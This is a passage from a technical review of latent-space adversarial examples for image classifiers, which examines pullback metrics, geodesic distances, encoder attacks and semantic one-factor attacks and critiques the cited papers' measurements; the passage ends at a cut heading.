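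Even good reconstructions are far from their sources in pixel distance. On average, reconstruction changed a face by an RMSE of 0.175 for one class and 0.205 for the other, more than 60 times the smallest pixel change that fooled an ordinary classifier. Yet the ordinary classifiers scored 98.4 per cent on reconstructed faces, compared with 97.6 per cent on the real photographs. This is good evidence that the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether it will affect classification. Latent metrics also cannot detect weaknesses to faint pixel perturbations, because reconstruction replaces the source's fine detail before the search begins.

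Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their metrics against human judgement. A change in the predicted gender of a generated face may not be a mistake, since the person does not exist and has no true gender. A probable latent code can also still produce an implausible image. At $e = 0.5$, about half of the smallest perturbations they found for faces produced visible artefacts, although the altered codes were more likely under the prior than the originals. The stronger decay at $e = 1$ gave better images.

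That decay makes the distances harder to interpret. The face codes have a scaled length of 1, so decay at $e = 1$ moves each of them by 0.293 before the search starts, over three times the 0.088 that the search then adds. The published figure leaves out the move caused by decay. Yet the decayed images looked close to their originals and generally kept their labels, while the shorter move made by the search was enough to change the prediction. At similar latent distances, the search also returned images that were visibly further from the originals against noise-trained classifiers than against ordinary ones. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) also compared 600 pairs of faces and found latent distance inconsistent with a perceptual distance until a change of coordinates brought the two closer.

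## When latent distance gives the wrong answer

A generator does not change the image at the same rate everywhere in latent space, so changing the coordinates could help for StyleGAN, a GAN that generates realistic faces. Latent distance can also be wrong because two equally good generators can give different distances between the same two images, and because an encoder can assign an image the wrong code.

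### Equal steps, unequal changes

Take a generator that turns two latent factors into an image of three pixels:

$$G(z_1, z_2) = (0.3\,z_1,\; 0.4\,z_1,\; 0.1\,z_2).$$

Raising $z_1$ by 1 changes the image by $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ in L2 norm, while raising $z_2$ by 1 changes it by 0.1. Both steps have a latent distance of 1, so an attacker with a latent budget of 1 can change the image five times as much through $z_1$ as through $z_2$.

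The pullback metric keeps track of these rates. It starts from the generator's Jacobian $J$, a table with one row per pixel and one column per factor, whose entries give how fast each pixel changes as each factor rises. The metric is the Jacobian transposed times itself:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

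A small step $\Delta z$ changes the image by $\sqrt{\Delta z^\top M\, \Delta z}$, which equals 0.5 and 0.1 for the two unit steps. The off-diagonal entries of $M$ are zero because the two factors affect different pixels.

This generator is linear, so $M$ is the same at every code, and stretching the first factor by five would make equal steps produce equal changes. A neural network has a different $M$ at each code, and no single stretch will do. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, therefore measure distance along a path $\gamma$ through latent space, adding up the change in the image on the way:

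$$\text{Length} = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma_t^\top M_{\gamma_t}\, \dot\gamma_t}\; dt.$$

The distance between two codes is then the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic, which need not be a straight line. Suppose the image changes at rate 1 everywhere except inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, where it changes at rate 10. The Euclidean distance between the codes $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ is 4. The straight path crosses the circle and has length $1 + 20 + 1 = 22$, while a path that goes around the edge of the circle has length about 4.5.

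The difference between straight-line distance and path length matters most near the boundary between classes. In a VAE trained on 0s and 1s, Arvanitidis and colleagues chose two codes close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and a third code far from the boundary on one side. The two codes near the boundary are the closest pair by straight-line distance, although they belong to different digits, but the two codes for the same digit are closer by path length.

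They also grouped codes by k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, and compared the groups with the true digits. Using path length instead of straight-line distance raised the F-measure (a score for agreement, where 100 per cent is perfect) from 77.6 to 94.3 per cent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8 to 89.5 per cent for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9 to 81.1 per cent for 5, 6 and 9.

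Part of that gain probably has little to do with visible change. The VAE's generator returns a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel, and the metric used in these tests adds a second term, $J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$, for how fast the standard deviations change. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that ordinary networks estimate these deviations poorly away from the training data, so they substituted a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This lengthens paths that cross the gaps between digits, which helps to separate a 0 from a 1 but doesn't show that distances between two 0s match the differences a viewer sees.

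Like pixel distance, path length also gives large values to harmless changes that alter many pixels. A path through image space can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the geodesic distance between two generated images is at least their pixel L2 distance. The 7 that moved sideways by one column is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ from its source in pixel distance, so its geodesic distance is at least 6.3. The 7 that became a 1 is only $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ from the same source. Its geodesic distance may be longer because the path has to pass through plausible digits, but path length ranks the two changes correctly only if this path is longer than the one for the shift.

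It is less clear how uneven real generators are. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on CelebA and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so straight latent lines were close to geodesics. This supports using straight lines for smooth transitions between faces, but it is weaker evidence for latent distance, since the three-pixel generator has no curvature and its unit steps still differ fivefold. The paper notes that it covers one type of network and two datasets, and that some differences between latent and geodesic distances remain.

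*Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) maps two-dimensional slices through the latent space of a diffusion model and finds boundaries between "phases" where the image changes abruptly. The ratio of image change to latent distance grows without limit at these boundaries, so even a tiny bound on latent distance may allow a very different image.

*How Molecular Generative Models Organize Molecular Identity* (2026) finds a related problem outside images and warns against treating a latent radius as a chemical distance. In one model, nearby codes decoded to chemically related molecules, but the straight-line distance between two neighbourhoods did not reliably predict how similar their molecules were. In another model, distance accounted for a third of the variation in similarity, largely because that model's code already contains physical and chemical properties.

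One could instead train the generator so that latent distance and path length agree. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) does this for data on individual cells, and checks whether the two distances give the same ranking of cells and the same nearest neighbours.

### Different codes for the same images

Suppose a generator has two latent factors, stroke thickness and slant, and someone rotates every code by 45 degrees. The rotated codes still follow the standard normal prior, and a second generator that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. Latent distances don't change, but each new factor mixes thickness and slant. A digit with thickness 1.5 and slant 0 now has the code $(1.06, 1.06)$, and bounding either number alone no longer bounds thickness.

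Another rearrangement that changes the distances is to rotate each circle of radius $r$ around the origin by an angle of $\pi(r-1)$. The circle of radius 1 stays still and the circle of radius 2 makes half a turn. Codes on a given circle are equally likely in all directions, so the rotated codes still follow the standard normal distribution. The image at $(1, 0)$ keeps its code, but the image at $(2, 0)$ moves to $(-2, 0)$. The distance between their codes grows from 1 to 3, though neither image has changed.

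```
before:                     (1,0) --- (2,0)       distance 1
after:   (-2,0) ----------- (1,0)                 distance 3
```

The twist can also change very short distances. A tiny step outwards from $(1, 0)$ becomes about 3.3 times as long, while a tiny step around the circle keeps its length. If the nearest adversarial code lay outwards from the source, the classifier would seem more than three times as robust in that direction after the twist.

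No quantity of unlabelled images can show which of these codes is the right one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for disentanglement. For any generative model with two or more latent factors that are independent under the prior, infinitely many other models produce the same distribution of images from codes that entangle those factors. A method trained only on images can't distinguish between these models, so a representation that is disentangled for one must be entangled for another. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the proof requires the factors to be independent, but that a similar result probably holds when they aren't.

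The theorem concerns arbitrary models and data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the structure of real data may lead a model to favour one solution. The paper concludes that learning disentangled representations needs either supervision or built-in assumptions about the method and the data. Thickness labels for some of the digits would rule out both the rotation and the twist, because a code that mixed thickness with slant would predict the labels badly.

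An ordinary VAE already has one such assumption. Its encoder describes its uncertainty about each image with a separate standard deviation for each factor, so it can represent a cloud of codes stretched along an axis but not a slanted one. The twist would generally turn a round cloud into a slanted one, which would raise the VAE's training loss. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, cite earlier work which found that standard disentanglement methods succeed only with this restriction. They suggest that the successes may therefore be artefacts of a poor approximation.

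They propose identifying the distances between codes instead of the factors. The twist doesn't change path length, because a path and its twisted version decode to the same sequence of images. They prove that geodesic distances agree between any two models that generate the same data distribution if the generators are smooth, never map two codes to the same image, lose no dimension anywhere and cover the same manifold. They also prove that straight-line distances are identifiable only if that manifold is flat. Their results leave a choice between flat generators, for which distance takes little computation, and curved ones, for which each distance requires its own optimisation.

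Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distance between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. They did this with a two-number code for three classes of MNIST digits and a 64-number VAE code for CelebA faces. Geodesic distances varied less across models than straight-line distances did, with t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA. This held for the face VAE even though it did not satisfy the theorem's conditions, since nothing prevented two codes from producing the same face. Faces along the straight and shortest paths looked much alike, but the distances still differed significantly.

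So retraining a generator on the same data is enough to change the latent distances it assigns, even if the architecture stays the same. But the experiment measured only stability, and a stable distance can still be wrong. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how one measures change in the image, which for photographs is usually by pixel distance. They argue that they use pixel distance only for infinitesimal steps along the manifold, but the lengths of those steps still add up to at least the pixel distance between the endpoints.

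*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) extends the argument to models with different architectures, losses and training data, which share the pullback metric if they meet the paper's conditions. It also cites a 2026 proof that straight-line distances do agree across models in one case. The proof applies to a family of models that learn codes without generating images, but only when the models train with the same loss on the same data points.

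### When the code does not match the image

Even with ideal coordinates, the distance depends on finding the image's code accurately. If the inverter places that code 0.4 away from where it should be, the distance to the nearest adversarial code can be wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction. Zhao and colleagues measured an average gap of only 0.37 between their two digit classifiers. Both classifiers shared an inverter, so its errors probably affected both averages in much the same way, but the distance for a single image can still be off by the full error.

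A generator trained only on plain 7s has no correct code for a 7 with the short crossbar that many Europeans add. The inverter might give a crossed 7 the same code as a plain one, and the latent distance between them would be zero. Čermák and Adam accept this limit in *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, where their attack can alter only images that the decoder can represent.

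An attacker can also aim at the encoder directly. *Adversarial examples for generative models* imagines two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes in place of images. The attacker supplies a picture that looks like a kitten to the sender, but its code decodes to something else for the receiver. To make such a picture $x^*$ from a source $x$, the attack minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x - x^*\|_2 + \|z_t - E(x^*)\|_2,$$

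where $E$ is the encoder and $z_t$ is the code the attacker wants. The first term keeps the alteration faint and the second pulls the code towards its target.

The experiments used a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained with a GAN's discriminator. On MNIST, the attack used 50-number codes and targeted the average code of a 0. The decoder reconstructed almost all of 100 altered digits as 0s. The alterations had an average pixel RMSE of 0.105, close to that of the speckled 7 from the start, and random noise of the same size caused no significant change in the reconstructions. On SVHN, the target was a single picture of a 0. The average RMSE was 0.051, and about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing 0s. Some of these alterations were visible. Of twelve altered house numbers shown, two looked like 0s even before reconstruction, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a 0.

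Encoding these pictures would give a large latent distance where a viewer sees a small change. The measurements by Zhao and colleagues and by Buzhinsky and colleagues are less prone to this error, because their adversarial images were generated from known codes. The risk comes with measuring the latent distance of a pixel attack, because the altered image must first go through an encoder. Searching for the nearest image the generator can produce, as Stutz and colleagues did, is safer. If the source image has a good reconstruction and the alteration is faint, that reconstruction is also close to the altered image, so the nearest generated image can't be far from it in pixels.

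The opposite error is also possible. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues change an image as much as they can while keeping the VAE's output close to the original output. On MNIST, the altered inputs were meaningless noise and differed from their sources by an average RMSE of 0.611, but the two reconstructions differed by only 0.059, less than the VAE's usual reconstruction error of 0.099. On CelebA, the inputs differed by 0.308 and the outputs by 0.029, and two face-recognition systems matched the outputs as the same person.

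The similar outputs suggest that the codes hardly moved, but Sun and colleagues do not report the distance between them. Their second experiment shows why similar images don't guarantee similar codes. They changed StyleGAN's intermediate code, the vector that controls the style of the face, as much as possible while keeping the generated face the same. The average pixel difference was 0.049, and both recognition systems again matched the two faces as one person. The size of the change in the code is hard to judge because the text gives deviations above 150 per cent, while the table of averages gives 0.188. The measure also divides each change by the original value, which exaggerates changes to numbers near zero. Still, the result fits the pullback metric, which can be close to zero in some directions, so a large change in the code can have little effect on the image.

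### Small steps that change the meaning

A short latent distance should mean that the image still shows the same thing. Čermák and Adam argue that this often fails near the latent code, where even a small perturbation may change what the image shows completely. The first layers of a generator settle the overall content and the later layers fill in detail. They split the generator into two parts, $D_2(D_1(z))$, and add the perturbation $p$ between them:

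$$x = D_2(D_1(z) + p).$$

The perturbation applies to the latent code if $D_1$ is the identity, and to the pixels if $D_2$ is the identity. The choice of where to split can therefore place the attack at either of these points or anywhere between them.

Čermák and Adam tried perturbing each of three intermediate layers of BigBiGAN, a GAN with its own encoder, to make a classifier mistake photographs of animals for broccoli. Perturbing the first of these layers turned one bird entirely black against a uniform background. In the third, the changes no longer followed the bird's outline and were close to pixel noise. Čermák and Adam recommend a layer in between, where the attack altered features such as beak length or fur texture. They chose these photographs by hand and judged them by eye, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

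A latent step can also carry an image into another class, which makes the adversarial example invalid. Swain, Kumar and colleagues, in *SPAT*, complain that three of the four earlier works on latent attacks they reviewed did not deal with these invalid examples. The usual safeguard, a separate generator for each class, becomes expensive when there are hundreds of classes. They train a single autoencoder on all classes instead, with one latent factor per class, and add a second term to its loss:

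$$L = L_{\text{class}}(z, y) + L_{\text{reconstruction}}(x, x').$$

The first term penalises a code $z$ that does not predict the label $y$. This pushes the codes of different classes apart, so a step of a given size is less likely to carry a 5 into the region of the 6s. The labels also help set the latent coordinates, which images alone cannot determine. The drawback is that the code has limited room, since for MNIST ten numbers must describe both the digit and how somebody wrote it. Swain and colleagues claim only that invalid examples become less likely.

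### Distances closer to perception

Some alternatives need no latent code. For their digits, Čermák and Adam used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. If each image has a total brightness of 1, shifting the 7 by one column moves all of its brightness one pixel, so the distance is 1. Turning the 7 into a 1 moves the brightness of the deleted bar down along the stem, and the distance is at least 2.46. The Wasserstein distance therefore ranks the shifted 7 as closer to the original than the 1, as it should, whereas pixel RMSE ranked them in the opposite order. Computing it requires a table with an entry for every pair of pixels, so Čermák and Adam could not use it for the larger ImageNet photographs.

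For photographs, the usual choice is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations inside it:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(a^l_{hw}(x) - a^l_{hw}(x')\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $a^l_{hw}(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at position $(h, w)$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ were fitted to the choices of people who saw an image patch with two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. Unlike latent distance, LPIPS is therefore directly linked to human perception, and it works on any pair of images without a generator. Swain and colleagues use it to score their adversarial examples, arguing that L2 distance and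 older quality measures disagree with human vision about blur and spatial shifts.

But LPIPS relies on an ordinary neural network, which has adversarial examples of its own. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that any search that minimises this kind of distance may exploit flaws in the distance itself. They study counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change in an image for a classifier to give another answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. The optimisation is the same as for an adversarial example, and the choice of distance largely determines whether the resulting change is meaningful or adversarial.

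They combine the pullback metric with features from a robust classifier, one trained to withstand pixel attacks. With $h_k$ for the activations of the classifier's layer $k$, $N_k$ for their number and $J_{h_k}$ for their Jacobian, the metric on images is

$$M_R(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, J_{h_k}(x)^\top J_{h_k}(x),$$

and the metric on latent codes is $J^\top M_R\, J$, with $J$ again the Jacobian of the generator. A latent step now counts as long if it changes the robust features a great deal, whatever it does to the pixels.

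The search starts with a chain of codes from the source to a real image of the other class. In the first phase, both ends stay fixed while the codes between them move to make the path as short as possible. In the second, the far end can also move, and the search shortens the path further while a growing penalty keeps that end classified as the other class. From time to time, the search cuts the path back to the closest point that the classifier already assigns to that class. Starting with a path to a real image of the other class helps the search avoid the nearest error, where a search that starts from the source alone tends to stop.

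Zaher and colleagues compared this method, PCG, with four others on photographs of animals, faces and plant leaves. The table shows their results for animals with StyleGAN2. Each number is a distance between the source and final images, and lower is better. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS that is more robust to adversarial attacks.

| Method | How it measures change during the search | Pixel L2 | Robust features | LPIPS | R-LPIPS |
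|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | pixels, with straight latent steps | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| VSGD | no distance, straight latent steps | 1.49 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| RSGD | pullback of pixel distance | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| RSGD-C | pullback of an ordinary classifier's features | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| PCG | pullback of a robust classifier's features | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

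All five methods changed the classifier's answer at least 92 per cent of the time. REVISE stayed closest to the source in pixels but moved almost nine times as far as PCG in robust features, and Zaher and colleagues describe its images as adversarial examples. PCG's lead on robust features is partly built in, because one robustly trained network guided it and another scored it. Its lead on ordinary LPIPS, 0.24 against 0.59 for the next best, is more convincing because PCG does not optimise for that measure.

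The pixel version of the pullback metric may not work as well on photographs as it does on digits. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that it gave smoother transitions between digits than straight lines did. On animal photographs, Zaher and colleagues found that it produced incoherent blends, while straight lines produced distorted animals of no clear class midway. Using an ordinary classifier's features instead of pixels improved the transitions but left fading and sudden changes of class. Only robust features gave smooth transitions. These were visual comparisons of selected examples.

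As a measure of robustness, the length of a PCG path would differ from latent distance, because PCG searches for the nearest image that convincingly belongs to the other class. That image should be further away than the nearest one the classifier gets wrong.

None of the works that propose these path lengths compares them with human judgements. Arvanitidis and colleagues compared theirs with digit labels, Syrota and colleagues with the same distances after retraining, and Zaher and colleagues with the features of other networks. Zaher and colleagues collected no new human data, so their claim that robust features match perception rests on earlier research. LPIPS has the firmest basis in human judgement among the distances considered here, but people judged small distorted patches, not whether a bird with a longer beak is still the same bird.

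## Making adversarial examples by changing latent values

Zhao and colleagues' ring search adds random noise to the whole latent code, so the attacker can't choose whether a 7 comes out thicker, more slanted or bent. If each latent factor controls one visible property, an attacker can change that property alone. Wang and colleagues released an attack of this kind in 2020. The journal version of their paper, *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation in Latent Space*, appeared online in August 2023 and in the December 2024 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*.

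In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues used attribute labels to alter single properties of an image. Their generators take a photograph of a face and an adjustable number for each labelled attribute, such as eyeglasses or age. With white-box access to a gender classifier, they used its gradients to adjust those numbers. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52 per cent when they changed only the eyeglasses, 35 per cent when they changed only the age, and 14 per cent when they changed only the nose shape.

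When one generator changed three attributes together, accuracy fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. Changing more attributes did not always lower accuracy further. A chain of three separate generators, for eyeglasses, age and nose shape, left accuracy at 18 per cent, which was higher than with nose shape alone. With a different type of generator and five attributes, the gradient search left accuracy at 70.4 per cent, while picking the most damaging of ten random settings left it at 32.8 per cent.

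Wang and colleagues' method for digits needs no attribute labels. The autoencoder finds the factors, and a person works out what each one does by looking at decoded images. The method does need class labels, because the attack depends on removing the class from the code.

### Separating style from class

A factor that makes a 7 thicker is useful to the attacker only if it leaves the digit a 7. Wang and colleagues therefore train a small classifier alongside the autoencoder. It sees only the latent code $z$ and tries to name the digit, while the encoder tries to make that impossible. With $q(c \mid z)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, and $C$ for the number of classes, the two losses are

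$$L_C = -\log q(y \mid z), \qquad L_E = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log q(c \mid z).$$

The classifier reduces $L_C$ by giving the true digit $y$ a high probability, while the encoder reduces $L_E$ by making the classifier's probabilities equal across all digits. For ten digits, $L_E$ is 2.30 when every class gets 10 per cent, and 4.15 when one class gets 91 per cent and the others get 1 per cent each. The preprint omits the minus sign from $L_E$, which would reward the encoder for making the class obvious, but its text describes the version above. The full training loss adds $L_E$ and the total-correlation penalty to the usual reconstruction and KL terms.

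This can't work perfectly, because the decoder receives only the code and needs some class information to draw the right digit. The reconstruction term therefore favours keeping class information in the code, while $L_E$ penalises it. The preprint's introduction mentions separate codes for class and style, but its formulas apply the penalty to the whole code. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their small classifier could still identify the digit, so it is unclear how safely one can change a "style" factor without also changing the class.

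The extra penalties also make the images blurrier. When the code doesn't determine exactly where a stroke ends, the decoder minimises squared pixel error by drawing an average of the possible edges, and that average is a grey smear. To counter this, Wang and colleagues first train a GAN on clean images. They then pass the original $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ through its discriminator and compare the activations $F^l$ in one layer:

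$$L_{\text{rec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F^l_{ij}(x) - F^l_{ij}(\hat{x})\right)^2.$$

Blur helps a discriminator recognise generated images, so this loss penalises blurred edges more than a pixel loss does.

### Searching along one factor

The search widens in rings, as Zhao and colleagues' does, but it moves only one of the 20 factors. It accepts a radius only if the $N$ steps sampled there pass three tests, and then returns the smallest step that changed the prediction. The tests are:

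- At least 10 per cent of the $N$ steps change the classifier's prediction.
- The structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered image and the source is at least 52 per cent.
- The step stays within a bound.

SSIM compares two images window by window and multiplies a score for brightness by a score for pattern. With $m$ for a window's mean brightness, $v$ for its variance and $v_{xx'}$ for the covariance of the two windows,

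$$\text{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2\,m_x m_{x'} + k_1}{m_x^2 + m_{x'}^2 + k_1}}_{\text{brightness}} \times \underbrace{\frac{2\,v_{xx'} + k_2}{v_x + v_{x'} + k_2}}_{\text{pattern}}.$$

The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1. Speckle lowers SSIM much more than smooth changes do. Brightening a flat grey window from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Moving each pixel of the original window up or down by 0.1 to create speckle gives the same pixel RMSE, but the SSIM drops to 0.08 with the usual constants.

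The size of the bound is unclear. The definition of the attack limits the step to $\epsilon$, and the default settings give $\epsilon = 0.1$, but the average latent distances in the results are more than ten times that. The 0.1 is probably the width of each ring, which the printed algorithm also calls $\epsilon$. The algorithm has a separate upper limit on the radius, but the preprint doesn't give its value. In one series of tests, Wang and colleagues moved factors by amounts from −10 to 10, although a standard normal factor lies more than 3 from zero in only about one image in 370.

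The attack targeted a LeNet with 99.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Under the 10 per cent test, changing one chosen factor succeeded for more than 80 per cent of images, and letting the attacker pick any factor raised this to 100 per cent. Adding random noise to the whole latent code never passed the test. For the illustrated 7, four factors changed the prediction while preserving the image's quality, including stroke thickness and the bend in the horizontal stroke.

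The 10 per cent test measures how often random steps fool the classifier, although an attacker needs only one that does. This design favours one-factor attacks. Along a single factor, a ring is just two short intervals, one on each side of the source's value. If thickening the strokes fools the classifier and thinning them doesn't, about half the samples succeed as soon as the ring passes the boundary. With noise on 20 factors and a flat boundary at distance $t$, hardly any samples cross at a radius just above $t$, and the share reaches 10 per cent only at about $3.5t$. The reported results are consistent with this explanation, since one-factor success fell towards zero once the required share rose above 50 per cent.

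### Faces and reusable steps

Twenty latent values are too few to represent a photograph of a face. For CelebA, Wang and colleagues train two autoencoders together, one on ordinary faces and one on faces with a chosen property, such as a smile. The encoders share their last layers and the decoders share their first layers, so both pairs use the same latent space. Encoding a face with the first encoder and decoding it with the second decoder then gives the same face with a smile. Another loss term requires that translating the face back recovers the original. This version needs a collection of smiling faces, so the attacker again relies on labels.

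The attack adds the same amount to all 4,096 numbers in one of the shared code's 256 feature maps. Adding 0.1 to each number gives a change with an L2 norm of $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$, so even a small shift to each number produces a large latent distance. The target was a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) that recognised people with 81.3 per cent accuracy.

If a factor means the same thing for every 7, an attacker could find a step that works on some 7s and apply it to all the others. This would avoid a new search for each image, so even a modest success rate could be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues call such a step a universal perturbation. For each of four factors, they averaged successful steps over up to 100 training images per digit and tried the result on 100 other images of the same digit. In one test, a step taken from a single image fooled LeNet on about 30 per cent of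 them, though the preprint elsewhere gives the usual rate as 10 to 20 per cent. Reusing random noise mostly fooled it on fewer than 10 per cent.

### Are one-factor changes stealthier?

Wang and colleagues used 100 test images from each of five classes to compare three kinds of attack: adding random noise to an ordinary latent code, changing one factor, and changing one factor with the sharpened autoencoder. They also measured the reused steps on MNIST. Hash difference compares short fingerprints of the two images' overall patterns, and lower is better. The preprint's text swaps hash difference and latent distance for CelebA, so the figures here follow its tables.

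| Attack | Latent distance | Pixel mean squared error | SSIM | Hash difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: random noise | 7.01 | 0.03 | 77.20% | 9.42 |
| MNIST: one factor | 2.23 | 0.02 | 81.85% | 9.14 |
| MNIST: one factor, sharpened | 1.16 | 0.01 | 84.32% | 7.82 |
| CelebA: random noise | 8.32 | 0.06 | 17.45% | 39.53 |
| CelebA: one factor | 5.97 | 0.05 | 30.86% | 18.41 |
| CelebA: one factor, sharpened | 5.24 | 0.04 | 32.34% | 16.21 |
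| MNIST, reused: random noise | 7.01 | 0.23 | 3.81% | 19.37 |
| MNIST, reused: one factor | 0.015 | 0.03 | 77.14% | 12.92 |
| MNIST, reused: one factor, sharpened | 0.016 | 0.01 | 88.32% | 10.82 |

Much of the drop in latent distance from 7.01 to 2.23 comes from changing fewer factors. Noise of equal size on all 20 factors has an L2 norm $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times that of noise on one. If the ordinary code also had 20 factors, a distance of 7.01 is equivalent to moving each one by about 1.57. The one-factor attack moved its factor further, by 2.23. The difference is larger for faces, where a distance of 8.32 spread evenly over a code of about a million numbers is about 0.008 per number, while a distance of 5.97 within one map is about 0.09 per number.

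Random noise is also a weak attack. Two unrelated codes of 20 standard normal numbers lie about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ apart, so noise of length 7.01 moves a digit's code further than replacing it with another digit's code would. Zhao and colleagues' search against their LeNet needed a change of only 14 per cent of the distance between unrelated codes. In any one latent space, the shortest successful change to the whole code can't be longer than the shortest successful change to one factor, because changing one factor also changes the code. A larger distance for whole-code noise is therefore due to the crude search or the different latent space.

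Each of the three attacks uses its own autoencoder, so their latent spaces differ. The KL term keeps the overall scale of the codes similar, but it doesn't fix how much the image changes per unit step in latent space. The fall from 2.23 to 1.16 with sharpening may only mean that the sharpened decoder changes the image more for the same step.

The reused steps make the latent distances even harder to trust. For random noise, the distance is 7.01 in both MNIST tests, yet the pixel error is nearly eight times as large in the second. For one-factor changes, the distance falls from 2.23 to 0.015 while the SSIM barely changes. Either the two tests used different units or one set of numbers is wrong.

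The image measures don't depend on the units of the code, and the one-factor attacks score better on them in both datasets. But the measures compare the altered image with the source, so they also include the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Sharpening reduces that error by design and would improve the scores even if the perturbation stayed the same. A row for images encoded and decoded with no change to the code would have separated the two effects.

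The changes to faces are not stealthy in absolute terms. Their average SSIM of 31 or 32 per cent is well below the attack's default threshold of 52 per cent, so Wang and colleagues must have lowered the threshold for faces or included images that fell below it. They didn't ask people whether the altered images looked natural or still showed the same person.

### Unbounded steps in a Stable Diffusion code

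Later attacks often use a large pretrained autoencoder instead of training one. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder converts the 196,608 values of a 256-by-256-pixel photograph into 4,096 numbers, arranged in four 32-by-32 grids. Each grid position mainly describes the patch of the image at the same place, so no single number represents a smile or a beard. The autoencoder is trained with only a very light KL penalty, so its codes need not follow a standard normal distribution. Buzhinsky and colleagues' argument for the L2 norm therefore doesn't apply to these codes.

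*Latent Magic* (2023) makes adversarial examples using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.0. It encodes a photograph, decodes the latent code, computes the classifier's loss on the result and moves the code in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this 30 times with a step rate of 0.005. It sets no bound on the change in latent space or in pixels, so only the number and size of the steps limit it. In one example, the largest pixel change was 0.82, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, but the alteration was hard to see.

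On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the latent attack cut the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from 83.7 to 2.0 per cent. The stepwise pixel attack, with an L-infinity limit of 10/255, cut it to 1.1 per cent. The latent attack transferred better to three other classifiers, whose accuracy averaged 40 per cent on its images and 53 per cent on the pixel attack's. When the attacks were built against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, a single-step pixel attack transferred better than the latent attack. It left the other three classifiers at 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for the latent attack.

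These comparisons set an unbounded attack against bounded ones, so the better transfer may simply come from larger changes. *Latent Magic* tries to correct for this with a score, the Similarity-Delta Measure. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's accuracy that the attack removes and $s$ the share of SSIM that it costs, both relative to images that have only been encoded and decoded. The paper assumes that fooling the classifier gets harder as fewer correctly classified images remain:

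$$\frac{da}{ds} = K(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{-\ln(1-a)}{s}.$$

The score is $K$, apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero and the logarithm of zero. (The printed formula again lacks the minus sign.) An attack that removes 90 per cent of the accuracy and 5 per cent of the SSIM scores $2.30/0.05 = 46$. An attack that removes 99 per cent of the accuracy and 10 per cent of the SSIM gets the same score.

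The latent attack scored between 150 and 225, and the pixel attack between 15 and 22. The top score, against the vision transformer, is doubtful because the paper finds the measure stable only when $a$ is between 0.6 and 0.995, and that attack removed over 99.7 per cent of the accuracy. A bigger problem is that the two attacks have different baselines. The latent attack is scored from the reconstruction, which leaves out the similarity lost in encoding and decoding, while the pixel attack is scored from the source, so all the lost similarity counts. The paper concedes that the comparison is unfair, but still takes the gap as some evidence that the latent attack is better.

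### A pixel budget after decoding

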